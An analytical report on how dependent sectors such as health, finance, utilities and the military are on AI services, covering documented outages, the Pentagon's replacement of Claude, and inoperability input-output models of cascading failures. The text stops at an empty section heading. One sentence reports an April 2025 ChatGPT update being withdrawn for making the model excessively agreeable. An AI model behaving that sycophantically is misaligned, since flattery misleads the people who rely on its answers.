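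Hospitals have adopted AI note-takers quickly. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, began offering one across its 40 hospitals in 2024. Doctors who lose access to it have to type their own notes, so they see fewer patients or work later. Losing scan-reading software can be more serious, because some of it moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's queue. Without it, a stroke patient may wait behind routine scans. The hospital would keep running, so a sector-wide measure of output would barely reflect the harm to that patient.

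When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals, dozens of Waymo's robotaxis stalled. Instapundit's *NOT GOOD* quotes an account in which they blocked intersections until tow trucks arrived. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that so many asked at once that a backlog formed. The driving software was working, but the remote staff it relied on as a fallback were too few to help cars across a whole city at once.

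Water utilities use AI for maintenance, monitoring and demand forecasting, according to RAND. Wessex Water, in England, uses machine learning to spot sewer blockages from level sensor readings. Controllers with fixed rules can run pumps and valves without AI, so a utility that lost its AI would probably keep supplying water but take longer to find blockages.

Government agencies use AI in many ways, but outside the military there is little sign that they need it. ARI's examples include reviewing drug applications, analysing medical images and predicting flight delays. Even the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, was still separate from much daily work in September 2026. An official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that staff could not connect it to other software, build agents with it or use it in their inboxes. Military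 intelligence had integrated AI much more deeply, as the Pentagon discovered when it tried to remove one supplier.

### Outages of minutes and hours

Several outages of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 provide small tests of how far other sectors depend on AI. On February 4, the chatbot, the coding tool and the interface used by other companies' software were down for 35 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026). On March 2, a fix came just over three and a half hours after the first notice, and new errors appeared on one model soon after, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026). Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) reports a 45-minute failure on June 18, and the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) reports one of less than an hour on July 27.

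After another outage on June 2, the consultancy Thoughtworks wrote that such failures slow programmers down, stop customer-support bots from sorting requests, and halt data processing that relies on the model (*Claude outage, June 2026*, 2026). It gave no measurements. A larger outage followed on June 23. The OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026) mentions no reports of direct physical harm from it. That is mildly reassuring, but a power company whose engineers lost an hour's work would have had no reason to report it.

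Stock markets offer better data because exchanges record every trade. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This suggests that some investors were using the chatbot to interpret announcements.

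*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) estimates the effect on small investors. It compares five-minute trading intervals during an outage with the same intervals on other days, controlling for each stock's recent returns, volatility and other characteristics. Retail trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages, and the number of trades was 6.3% lower. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a placebo test found no effect. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also finds that prices took longer to reflect information during outages.

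A small part of retail trading appears to depend on ChatGPT at the moment of the trade, or is at least delayed until an outage ends. The exchanges kept matching buyers with sellers during the outage, so an analyst would conclude that finance still performed its basic functions, although slightly fewer customers were trading.

### Four days, and a month in Italy

The best-known longer withdrawal happened in 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. Italy's data protection authority blocked it on April 1 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. They compared changes among users in Italy with changes among users in Austria and France over the same days, to cancel out anything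 that affected all three countries.

In its first two business days, the ban cut the daily chance that Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new software release by 1.2 percentage points, from a normal 2.4%. The paper became known for finding that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50%, but that figure is based only on this narrow measure. Broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers who listed no organisation. By the third business day, the fall in releases was no longer detectable.

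*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger study of over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. The 50% fall does not appear in the new results. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they were no longer dealing with ChatGPT's mistakes, but this effect then shrank.

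Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard throughout, and many could reach ChatGPT itself through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one new tool when several replacements were available. Its findings are also dated. By 2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and nobody has repeated the study with programmers who work that way.

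In a small South Korean study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users went without any language model for four working days and recorded each moment when they wanted one. Their work took longer than they expected. Some put tasks off until the study ended, one worked overtime or rearranged her schedule, and others accepted lower-quality work. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

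Six of the ten participants were students, and the researchers chose people who scored high on a dependence scale, so the results are weak evidence of how common such dependence is. They do show what form it takes. Nobody's work stopped altogether, but participants coped partly by postponing things, which works much better for four days than for four months.

### Losing the computers

AI also fails when the computers it runs on fail. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' northern Virginia region disrupted thousands of companies for about 15 hours. The AI search company Perplexity went down, as did the payment app Venmo and several British banks' apps. According to Amazon, two automatic processes clashed while updating the internet address of a database service and left the address blank. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services that relied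 on the database took much longer to recover.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones did more lasting damage in the Gulf, hitting two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaging a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirates region went offline. A zone is a group of data centres that Amazon keeps separate so that one accident cannot stop them all. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists disruption to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

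Recovery was slow. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 Amazon services in the Emirates were still disrupted at the end of April. A second zone in Bahrain failed that month, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering data customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirates zones.

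Most customers avoided this loss by moving. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon began advising Bahrain customers to leave after the first zone failed, and most left before the second failed. They had several weeks' warning and somewhere to move to. A customer with only one copy of its data had no substitute.

Both events show that finance and government depend on cloud computing, which already belongs to the Information Technology sector. A payment app that stops because its database is unreachable would have stopped even if AI did not exist. The events are evidence of dependence on AI only where the lost computers were running models. The US military, for example, ran the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

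### Replacing a supplier

The Pentagon spent more than seven months removing Claude, Anthropic's AI model. By early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and analysts used Claude through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for organising intelligence. On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month phase-out, after Anthropic insisted on contract terms that restricted mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A March 6 memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology. It allowed one exception, for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

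The department announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of technology, had told Vincent and other reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". But people familiar with the system told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including for intelligence and operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

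Rival models were available from the start, so the delay in replacing Claude came from rebuilding software and certifying new systems. According to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, Palantir had built prompts and automated workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of Maven. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

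The change probably did not need to take seven months, because some officials delayed it in the hope that the dispute would end. The figure is also a poor guide to the effects of a sudden failure, since Claude kept running for much of the phase-out. If Claude had become unavailable on February 28, the day the war with Iran began, the military would have had to rely on human analysts and Excel until another model was certified. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

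### Losing the people who could take over

Most of the fallbacks in the table are people. In their December 2026 Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to leave fewer people to fall back on. They say AI is becoming essential to the power grid, transport safety and communications networks. They also warn that going back to the old methods will become harder and more expensive, so they say operators should build in safeguards now.

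They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that remain today. They expect the stakes to be higher this time. A failed model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

A utility comes to depend on AI when it no longer has enough staff to do the work without it. Suppose a utility needed 12 people to sort repair reports and now needs three, because software does most of the sorting. If the software fails just after it is introduced, all 12 are still there and can sort the reports themselves. If it fails two years later, the remaining three can handle only a quarter of the reports. They can clear the backlog from a one-day outage once the software returns, but a month-long outage leaves more than three weeks' worth of reports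 unsorted, including urgent ones about burst pipes.

Skill can also fade in people who keep their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. All ten participants in the Korean diary study said language models had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Oh and colleagues, who ran that study, prefer to see the gaps as a sign that people had reorganised their work around the tools.

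The Carnegie argument's claim about the present looks too strong in light of the outages. Hosted AI failed repeatedly in 2026, once for several hours, without any documented interruption to power, water or telephone service. If AI were already as essential to those services as electricity is, the outages should have caused noticeable disruption. Utilities may still depend on models they run themselves, but those models kept working, so there is no comparable test of that dependence.

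The claim about reversal is better supported. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models only since 2024, and it had money, rival suppliers and a direct order from its leadership, but it still missed its deadline. The Italian result is only weak evidence against the claim, because people lose programming skills over years, and a short outage can't show whether that is happening.

A better one would be the exercise suggested earlier for grid operators, with the AI switched off, if companies in every sector ran it each year and measured how much of their normal work they could still do. Aviation has faced the same problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* similarly argues for stress-testing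 AI infrastructure because the consequences of digital failures are not well understood.

### Breadth, speed and substitutability

These scores apply to hosted AI services in late 2026.

AI's *breadth* is low. All seven sectors use AI, but none has a documented case of losing its basic service because a hosted model failed. AI therefore falls far short of even the looser, nine-sector standard for a lifeline. Military intelligence comes closest to this kind of dependence, but it is only one function within government.

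The *speed* at which an AI outage takes effect is much higher for individual tasks than for whole sectors. A support bot or a coding assistant stops within seconds, and trading volumes dip during the outage. The effect on a sector's main output takes days or weeks to build up, if it appears at all, because most hosted AI still advises people who can act without it. This delay shortens with each task that AI starts to carry out itself instead of advising on.

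*Substitutability* depends on how deeply an organisation has built the model into its work. Someone using a chatbot to draft text can switch to a competitor's in a minute, but an organisation with certified systems and years of accumulated workflows may need most of a year to switch, and relies on its staff until then. On current evidence, AI is fairly easy to replace in most infrastructure work and hard to replace in a few important places. The scores for breadth and speed would both rise if operators laid off the staff they now fall back on.

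## Calculating how an AI outage spreads between sectors

Scoring sectors one at a time leaves out how disruption in one sector affects the others. A bank that can operate without AI might still lose its network connection if its telephone company cannot. Analysts often calculate these knock-on losses with the inoperability input-output model, which converts an initial loss in one sector into a final loss for every sector. Inoperability is the share of normal output that a sector loses, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

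### From Leontief's tables to inoperability

The arithmetic comes from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics for a model based on tables of what each industry buys from every other. In symbols:

`x = Ax + c`

Here x is a list of the industries' total outputs, and c is final demand, meaning what households, governments and other final customers buy. A is a grid of "technical coefficients", each of which is the value of one industry's product that another industry uses to make a dollar's worth of its own. Everything an industry makes goes either to another industry (Ax) or to a final customer (c).

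In *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Barker and Santos use a two-sector example. Sector 1 produces $1 million of goods a day and Sector 2 produces $2 million. Sector 2 buys $500,000 a day from Sector 1, so the coefficient for that purchase is 0.25. If consumers order more from Sector 2, Sector 1 has to make more too. Sector 1 also buys from Sector 2, so the extra orders go back and forth in ever smaller amounts.

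Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted this equation to describe failures instead of purchases. Its usual form is:

`q = A*q + c*`

- `q` is the list of final losses, one for each sector.
- `c*` is the list of initial losses, which the event causes directly.
- `A*` is a grid of dependency coefficients. Each one is the share of its output that one sector loses if another fails completely. A coefficient of 0.5 means that it loses half, and 0 means that it loses nothing.
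- `A*q` is the loss that each sector suffers because of failures in the others.

The unknown q is on both sides because the sectors affect each other. Solving for it gives:

`q = (I − A*)⁻¹c*`

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences* (Sellevåg, 2021), a Norwegian defence research note, shows that the inverse equals the sum I + `A*` + `A*`² + `A*`³ + … The first term gives the initial loss, the second gives the loss it causes directly in other sectors, the third gives the loss that those losses cause, and so on. The total is finite as long as the dependencies are weak enough that each term adds less than the one before.

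### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each cell shows the share of its output that the row's sector would lose if the column's sector failed completely.

| Sector that loses output | Energy fails | Communications fail | AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | – | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Communications | 0.40 | – | 0.05 |
| AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |
| Finance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

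Nothing in the example depends on finance, so it has no column.

Suppose half of all AI services fail. In the first round, energy loses 5% of its output (0.10 × 50%), communications lose 2.5% and finance loses 10%. In the second round, communications lose another 2% because of the energy loss, and AI loses a further 4.25% because its power supply and network connections have worsened. Finance loses another 2.5%. Later rounds add less and less. The next table gives the totals for this event and for an initial loss of half the energy supply, then repeats both with finance much more dependent on AI.

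| Initial loss | Finance's AI coefficient | AI | Energy | Communications | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of AI | 0.20 | 56.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| 50% of energy | 0.20 | 45.8% | 55.8% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| 50% of AI | 0.60 | 56.1% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 37.5% |
| 50% of energy | 0.60 | 45.8% | 55.8% | 24.6% | 54.1% |

In the first row, a third of finance's loss is indirect. If energy and communications did not depend on AI, finance would lose only the 10% from the first round. That may be closer to the present situation, because people in those sectors still use hosted AI mostly for advice.

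In the last two rows, finance depends twice as much on AI as on energy, with coefficients of 0.60 and 0.30, yet it loses more in the energy failure because AI also depends on energy. Losing half the energy supply cuts AI by 45.8%, which alone cuts finance's output by 27.5%. Finance loses another 26.6% through its own need for electricity and communications. Even with the maximum AI coefficient of 1, finance would lose more in the energy failure (72.4%) than in the AI failure (59.9%).

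Backup power at data centres could reverse the order, making an AI failure worse for finance than an energy failure. Suppose generators and fuel cut AI's energy coefficient from 0.60 to 0.10, while finance's AI coefficient stayed at 0.60. Finance would then lose 35.4% in the AI failure and 34.3% in the energy failure. An analyst comparing AI with energy as a lifeline therefore needs to know how much backup fuel data centres keep.

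### An hour, a month and a deliberate shutdown

The solution above gives the losses once every knock-on effect has run its course, however long that takes. A dynamic version moves forward in steps of an hour or a day:

`q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A*q(t) + c*(t) − q(t)]`

Together, the first two terms in the brackets give the loss each sector is moving toward, and the third gives its current loss. K contains a recovery rate for each sector, which is the fraction of the gap between these losses that the sector closes in one step. Analysts can estimate the rate from recovery times. In Sellevåg's example, a sector recovers from total failure to a 5% loss in 30 days, which gives a rate of ln(1/0.05)/30, or about 0.10 a day.

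The next table applies that rate to energy, communications and finance in the invented example, with finance's AI coefficient back at 0.20. AI itself responds at once. The first two cases are outages that begin with the loss of half of AI, as if a few large providers had failed. The third is a deliberate shutdown of all AI, which a government might order if it found a dangerous flaw in the leading models.

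| Event | Energy loss at the end | Communications loss at the end | Finance loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AI fails for an hour | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Half of AI fails for 30 days | 5% | 4% | 13% |
| All AI shut down for 30 days | 10% | 8% | 24% |

The one-hour outage has almost no effect, much like the real outages of 2026. But this result depends almost entirely on the recovery rate. If finance responded at 0.10 an hour instead of 0.10 a day, it would lose 1% within the hour. Using a single rate for a whole sector also hides the difference between a fraud check, which stops in seconds, and a report that can wait until next week.

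After a month, finance's loss is close to the 15.0% from the static calculation. The recovery is less believable. The same rate governs decline and recovery, so a week after AI came back, finance would still be losing about 8% of its output. Bank staff would probably resume most of their work the day their software returned and spend the week on the backlog.

For the shutdown, where AI's initial loss is 100%, the ordinary formula gives a final loss of 112%, which is impossible, so the calculation here holds AI's loss at 100%. If the shutdown continued indefinitely, energy would lose 10.5% and finance 26.8%.

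A shutdown also differs from an accident in ways that an analyst would have to add to the calculation by hand. The computers are undamaged and still have power, so AI can return quickly once someone decides to restart it. The organisers can also give warning and exempt some users. If they let grid operators keep their AI, energy's eventual loss falls from 10.5% to 0.3%, and finance's falls from 26.8% to 22.1% because finance also depends on energy. Customers of a failed provider can switch to a rival, but a general shutdown closes the rivals too, so finance's AI coefficient should be higher in a shutdown than in an outage at one company.

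Stocks of finished goods can delay the losses. In one of Barker and Santos's examples, an accident stops 15% of production in Sector 2 and costs the two sectors $2.15 million over 30 days. If Sector 2 has $400,000 of finished goods in store, enough to cover the shortfall for a little over a day, the cost falls to $1.64 million. Nobody can store answers to questions that users have not asked yet, but a standby model or trained staff can provide a similar reserve. A reserve that lasts a day would fully cover an hour-long outage but very little of a month-long one.

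Coefficients can also change during an outage. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio) gives the example of a telephone network that keeps working on backup units in a minor power failure but stops in a complete blackout. The paper argues that the coefficient should rise with the severity of the failure, and cites earlier work in which it rises with duration. The invented example keeps AI's dependence on energy at 0.60 throughout the outage. For a data centre with 12 hours of fuel, the coefficient should be near 0 in the first hour of a blackout and near 1 on the second day.

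### Where the coefficients would come from

Haimes and Jiang's original version described physical connections, as do the coefficients in the invented example. An engineer estimates each coefficient by studying how one system uses the other and what would stop if the other failed. Sellevåg notes that this takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems, because when a connection is uncertain, the engineer must work through every scenario and average the results. To estimate a bank's dependence on AI, an engineer would need to know which of its processes call a hosted model, what each process does when the call fails, and how much of the bank's output passes through it.

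Most later work has used national accounts instead, since statistical agencies already publish what industries buy from each other. *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures* (Haimes, Santos and colleagues, 2008) describes a version based on data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. This saves much work, but it assumes that two sectors depend on each other physically as much as they do commercially.

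These accounts have no separate row for AI. They combine payments to AI companies with payments for other software and data services, and they count AI chips under manufacturing. An analyst therefore needs other data to separate an AI outage from an outage of the entire information industry. Some AI use involves no purchase to record, for example when a hospital runs a free model on computers it already owns.

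An AI row would be of limited help, because spending is a poor measure of dependence on something whose price is falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a bank pays $13 million for AI this year, the price falls 13-fold and the bank triples its use, next year's bill will be $3 million. A coefficient based on spending would fall by more than three-quarters even though the bank relied on AI for three times as much work. If the bank bought more expensive models instead, the coefficient would rise even if the bank had not become more dependent on AI.

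*Expert estimates* avoid both problems. *Critical infrastructure dependency assessment using the input–output inoperability model* (Setola, De Porcellinis and Sforna, 2009) proposed finding the coefficients this way because money is only one dimension of dependence. In Sellevåg's description of the method, operators rate how badly losing another service would affect their own, for outages of different lengths, and state how confident they are. Operators generally know what they would lose themselves but find it hard to predict what their customers would lose. To estimate how an AI outage would affect banks, an analyst should therefore ask the banks rather than the AI companies.

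The experts would still be guessing about an event that few of them have experienced. The annual exercises with AI switched off, suggested in the previous section, would give them some evidence for their estimates. The fall in retail trading during ChatGPT outages is one of the few effects measured so far, and it covers only a small part of finance.

An analyst could still model an AI outage the way *C-SWIM* (2026) models the loss of satellites, another shared service. The study estimates what the US economy would lose if a once-in-100-years solar storm disabled satellites. It uses a separate grid for the share of each sector's productivity that depends on each type of satellite service. The coefficients are ranges, and the study repeats the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from them. In the invented example, a range of 0.20 to 0.60 for finance's AI coefficient would put finance's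 loss from the AI failure between 15.0% and 37.5%.

### Lost customers and lost supplies

A more basic problem with the accounts-based version is that its dependency coefficients measure what a supplier loses when its customer stops buying. To calculate them, the analyst multiplies each of Leontief's technical coefficients by the buyer's output and divides by the seller's. In Barker and Santos's example, Sector 2's purchases from Sector 1 have a technical coefficient of 0.25. Multiplying by Sector 2's output of $2 million and dividing by Sector 1's output of $1 million gives 0.50, the share of Sector 1's output that Sector 2 buys. If Sector 2 fails, Sector 1 loses half its sales.

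An AI outage mainly harms the AI industry's customers, but the accounts-based version would mostly calculate losses for the industry's suppliers. Finance's AI coefficient would be the share of financial services that AI companies buy. A bank with no AI companies among its customers would have a coefficient of zero, even if it used a hosted model to screen every payment it made. The largest calculated losses would be among companies that sell electricity, chips and buildings to the AI industry.

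A supply-driven version, named after Ambica Ghosh, uses the same table in the opposite direction to follow losses from suppliers to their customers. If Sector 1 produces $100,000 less, Sector 2, which buys half of Sector 1's output, receives $50,000 less and produces $50,000 less. This direction suits an outage, but the calculated losses still depend on the price of the missing supplies. In this model, a bank that loses $1 million of AI services loses $1 million of output, whether the AI wrote newsletters or approved card payments.

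Another option is to treat the missing service as a critical input, without which nothing else can work. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, applied different models to three US blackouts to see how much this choice matters. These are the indirect US losses for the blackouts after Hurricane Ian in 2022, with the initial shock estimated from the hours households spent without power.

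| Model | What it includes | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inoperability | Losses to suppliers | $29.3 million |
| Leontief and Ghosh combined | Losses to suppliers and customers | $76.5 million |
| Critical input | The same percentage loss in every sector as in electricity | $3.78 billion |

The highest estimate is about 130 times the lowest, for the same blackouts and household data. The estimates also depend on how the initial shock is measured. When Sprintson and Oughton measured it from the loss of light in satellite images, the critical-input estimate rose to $14.1 billion.

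The critical-input model does not allow for generators or other substitutes, and Sprintson and Oughton consider it best suited to short outages. The choice of model would nearly determine whether an analysis finds AI to be a lifeline, because treating AI as a critical input assumes that it is one, while using the accounts-based model almost rules that out.

### Criticisms and replies

*Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) argues that the model is a straightforward, though potentially very relevant, application of standard input-output analysis. An analyst could get the same percentages by calculating losses in dollars with Leontief's equation and dividing them by normal output. Expressing losses as percentages makes sectors of different sizes easier to compare, but it adds no information about how failures spread. This applies to the version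 based on economic accounts, since coefficients from engineers or operators do contain information that Leontief's tables lack.

In *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, Jan Oosterhaven (2025) warns that the simple mathematics of these models is dangerous because it leads to faulty applications. Oosterhaven's older objection to the inoperability model is that it has to represent a loss of supply as a loss of demand, which is impossible for some industries. Mines, for example, sell almost nothing to final customers, so removing all of that demand reduces mining output in the model much less than a serious accident would in reality. An AI company that sells mostly to other businesses would raise the same problem.

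Treating lost production as lost demand also counts some losses twice. Suppose a disaster halves production in every industry, and each dollar of final demand supports two dollars of output on average. If an analyst enters the lost production as lost final demand, the model doubles it and calculates a 100% loss of output. The lost production already includes the fall in trade between industries, and the model adds that fall again.

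The model also leaves out gains that partly offset a disaster's losses. When one supplier fails, customers turn to others, which then produce more. Because its coefficients are fixed, the model cannot represent chatbot users switching to a competitor. Oosterhaven concludes that governments should not use its results to decide which industries to protect first.

These critics also object to the Ghosh version because it lets any input replace any other, so a factory could in principle run without workers if it had enough of everything else. Oosterhaven prefers models in which prices change and buyers switch suppliers. These are more realistic, but they need estimates of how readily buyers switch, and few exist for AI.

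The model's developers had conceded some of this before the main criticisms appeared. In 2008, Haimes and colleagues described it as an inexpensive way to get average results for a country or region. They warned that averages can hide damage concentrated in one place and recommended combining their models with other methods. By then they had added the dynamic version and a version for several regions.

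Barker and Santos acknowledge that earlier dynamic studies may have overestimated losses by ignoring inventories, which their version of the model includes. According to Sellevåg, analysts often limit the initial loss to 10% because a larger shock would change the structure of the economy and make the model's coefficients wrong. That limit would exclude the AI shutdown in the earlier table and both outages.

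Sprintson and Oughton summarise a study of the 2003 blackout that used a method similar to Ghosh's to estimate the losses of electricity customers. The study put inoperability at 26% on the first day, 20% on the second and 7% on the third. The estimated total loss was up to $6.53 billion, of which $2.12 billion was the direct effect of the lost power. The rest, about two-thirds of the total, depends on the coefficients.

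Other economists have measured inoperability without the model. For the 1995 Kobe earthquake, they calculated how much the region's industries had lost by comparing its input-output tables from before and after the disaster. This avoids the argument about demand and supply, but it can only be done after the event.

Adding features such as stocks and regions does not correct the direction of the accounts-based coefficients. Expert estimates correct it because operators state directly what they would lose as users. These estimates involve guesswork, but they are the better choice for AI. The analyst would still have to cap losses at 100% and allow for customers who switch.

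### Studies of cloud failures

There does not seem to be a published inoperability model with AI as a separate sector. The nearest equivalent is a study of cyber risks by Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2022), in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, which uses the dynamic version. One of its six scenarios is a long outage at a major cloud provider. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, a later summary, gives these estimates of US losses for four of the scenarios:

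| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider failure | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |
| Telecommunications failure lasting about a week | $1.5 billion |
| Hospitals lose records and other systems for two to three weeks | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |
| Simultaneous failure of IT in several critical sectors | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |

The cloud failure costs the least of the six, which Eling attributes to a relatively quick recovery. The estimates for hospitals vary tenfold because they assume different recovery times and different levels of initial disruption. An estimate for AI would be at least as sensitive to these assumptions, since recovery could mean anything from restarting a server to the Pentagon's seven months of replacing Claude.

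Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider Could Cost US Economy* reports an estimate by Lloyd's and the risk-modelling company AIR that the US economy would lose about $15 billion if a leading cloud provider were offline for three to six days. Businesses outside the 1,000 largest would bear 63% of the loss. The estimate is at least 12 times Eling's figure, which was calculated by a different method. The scenarios also differ, so the method explains only part of the gap. Neither figure can be used to estimate the loss from an AI outage, because most of what runs in the cloud is ordinary software.

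A cloud or AI failure usually begins at one company, but input-output tables describe whole industries. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* extends the sector-level method to incidents at individual firms and distinguishes cascades from common-cause failures. Its firm-level approach would suit AI, since an outage at Anthropic doesn't stop Google's models.

### Network and agent-based simulation

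The main alternatives to input-output models represent individual facilities or decisions. In a network simulation, the analyst maps substations, cables, data centres and users, removes one item, and calculates what can still flow through the rest. This can reveal that two AI providers share a cable, which a sector-wide coefficient would not show.

An agent-based simulation gives each company or user a set of rules and lets them react to each other. Suppose two AI providers each receive 50 requests a second and can handle 60. If one fails and all its users switch, the other receives 100. If it answers 60 and rejects the rest, users lose 40% of the service. If the overload crashes it, they lose all of it. A model with fixed coefficients would put the direct loss at 50% in either case.

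According to Sellevåg, these methods can be very accurate, but they require a lot of computing, and the data they need are hard to get. For AI, much of the data would have to come from companies that don't publish where their models run or how much spare capacity their data centres have.

Clavijo Mesa and colleagues combine the two approaches. They represent a power grid and a water system as networks, simulate many combinations of failures, and use the results to calculate the coefficients of a dynamic inoperability model. Each system has five operating states, and its effect on the other system depends on its state. For AI, an analyst could start with one region's data centres, power supply and network links, where the physical connections are easiest to establish. The analyst could then use expert estimates for the banks and hospitals that depend on this infrastructure.

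## Failures that many sectors share because they use the same models

The calculations in the previous section follow a loss from a supplier to its customers, and then to their customers. This method works well for a blackout but less well for a common-cause failure, such as a fault in a foundation model that a hospital, a bank and a water utility all use.

An analyst can represent such an event in the inoperability formula by entering an initial loss for several sectors at once, but has to know beforehand which losses would occur together. A table of sectors lists the hospital under health and the bank under finance, but does not record whose model each one uses.

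### Four failures besides an outage

A provider's outage is the most familiar shared failure. These four failures can also affect many sectors at once, and the service keeps running during most of them.

| Failure | Does the service keep running? | Whom it reaches | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Usually | Users who receive updates automatically | The provider restores the old version |
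| Shared flaw | Yes | Everyone with that model, including on their own computers | A corrected model, which local users must install themselves |
| Change of policy | Yes, except for the customers or uses it excludes | Hosted customers in the excluded group | A new agreement or a new supplier |
| Plausible wrong answers | Yes | Anyone who acts on them | Someone notices, then corrects the decisions |

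On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations that day because the update disrupted both directly, not because the failure spread from one sector to the other. Hosted foundation models reach their users in much the same way, through one company's automatic updates.

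An AI update can also be faulty without causing a crash. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it had made the model excessively agreeable, although the service ran normally throughout.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a customer can lose access to a working model because of a disagreement over terms. If a provider changed its terms for all hospitals, or retired an old model on a fixed date, many customers would lose access at once.

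### Wrong answers from a working service

Inoperability measures lost output, so it misses output that arrives on time but is wrong. Suppose hospitals, banks and utilities together send a model 10,000 requests a day, and an update raises its share of wrong answers from 1% to 3%. Inoperability stays at 0 because every request still gets a reply, but the model now gives 200 extra wrong answers a day. If staff catch 80% of them, 40 a day get through. If nobody traces the problem to the update for ten days, people will have acted on 400 extra wrong answers.

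Counting the extra wrong answers as lost output would give an inoperability of 0.02, but it would treat a misread scan as if nobody had read it. An unread scan stays in the queue, where someone can see it, while a misread one leaves the queue and the patient goes home. The inoperability would also return to 0 once the provider fixed the model, even though staff would still have to find and reverse the bad decisions. Wrong answers also don't trigger the usual fallbacks, because people go back to manual work when a screen is blank, not when it shows a confident answer.

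The analyst needs at least four figures: the extra error rate, the share of errors that people catch, the time until someone finds the cause, and the harm from each error that gets through. That harm ranges from a clumsy email to a dangerous instruction in a control room, so an average for a whole sector would be of little use.

### The beta-factor model

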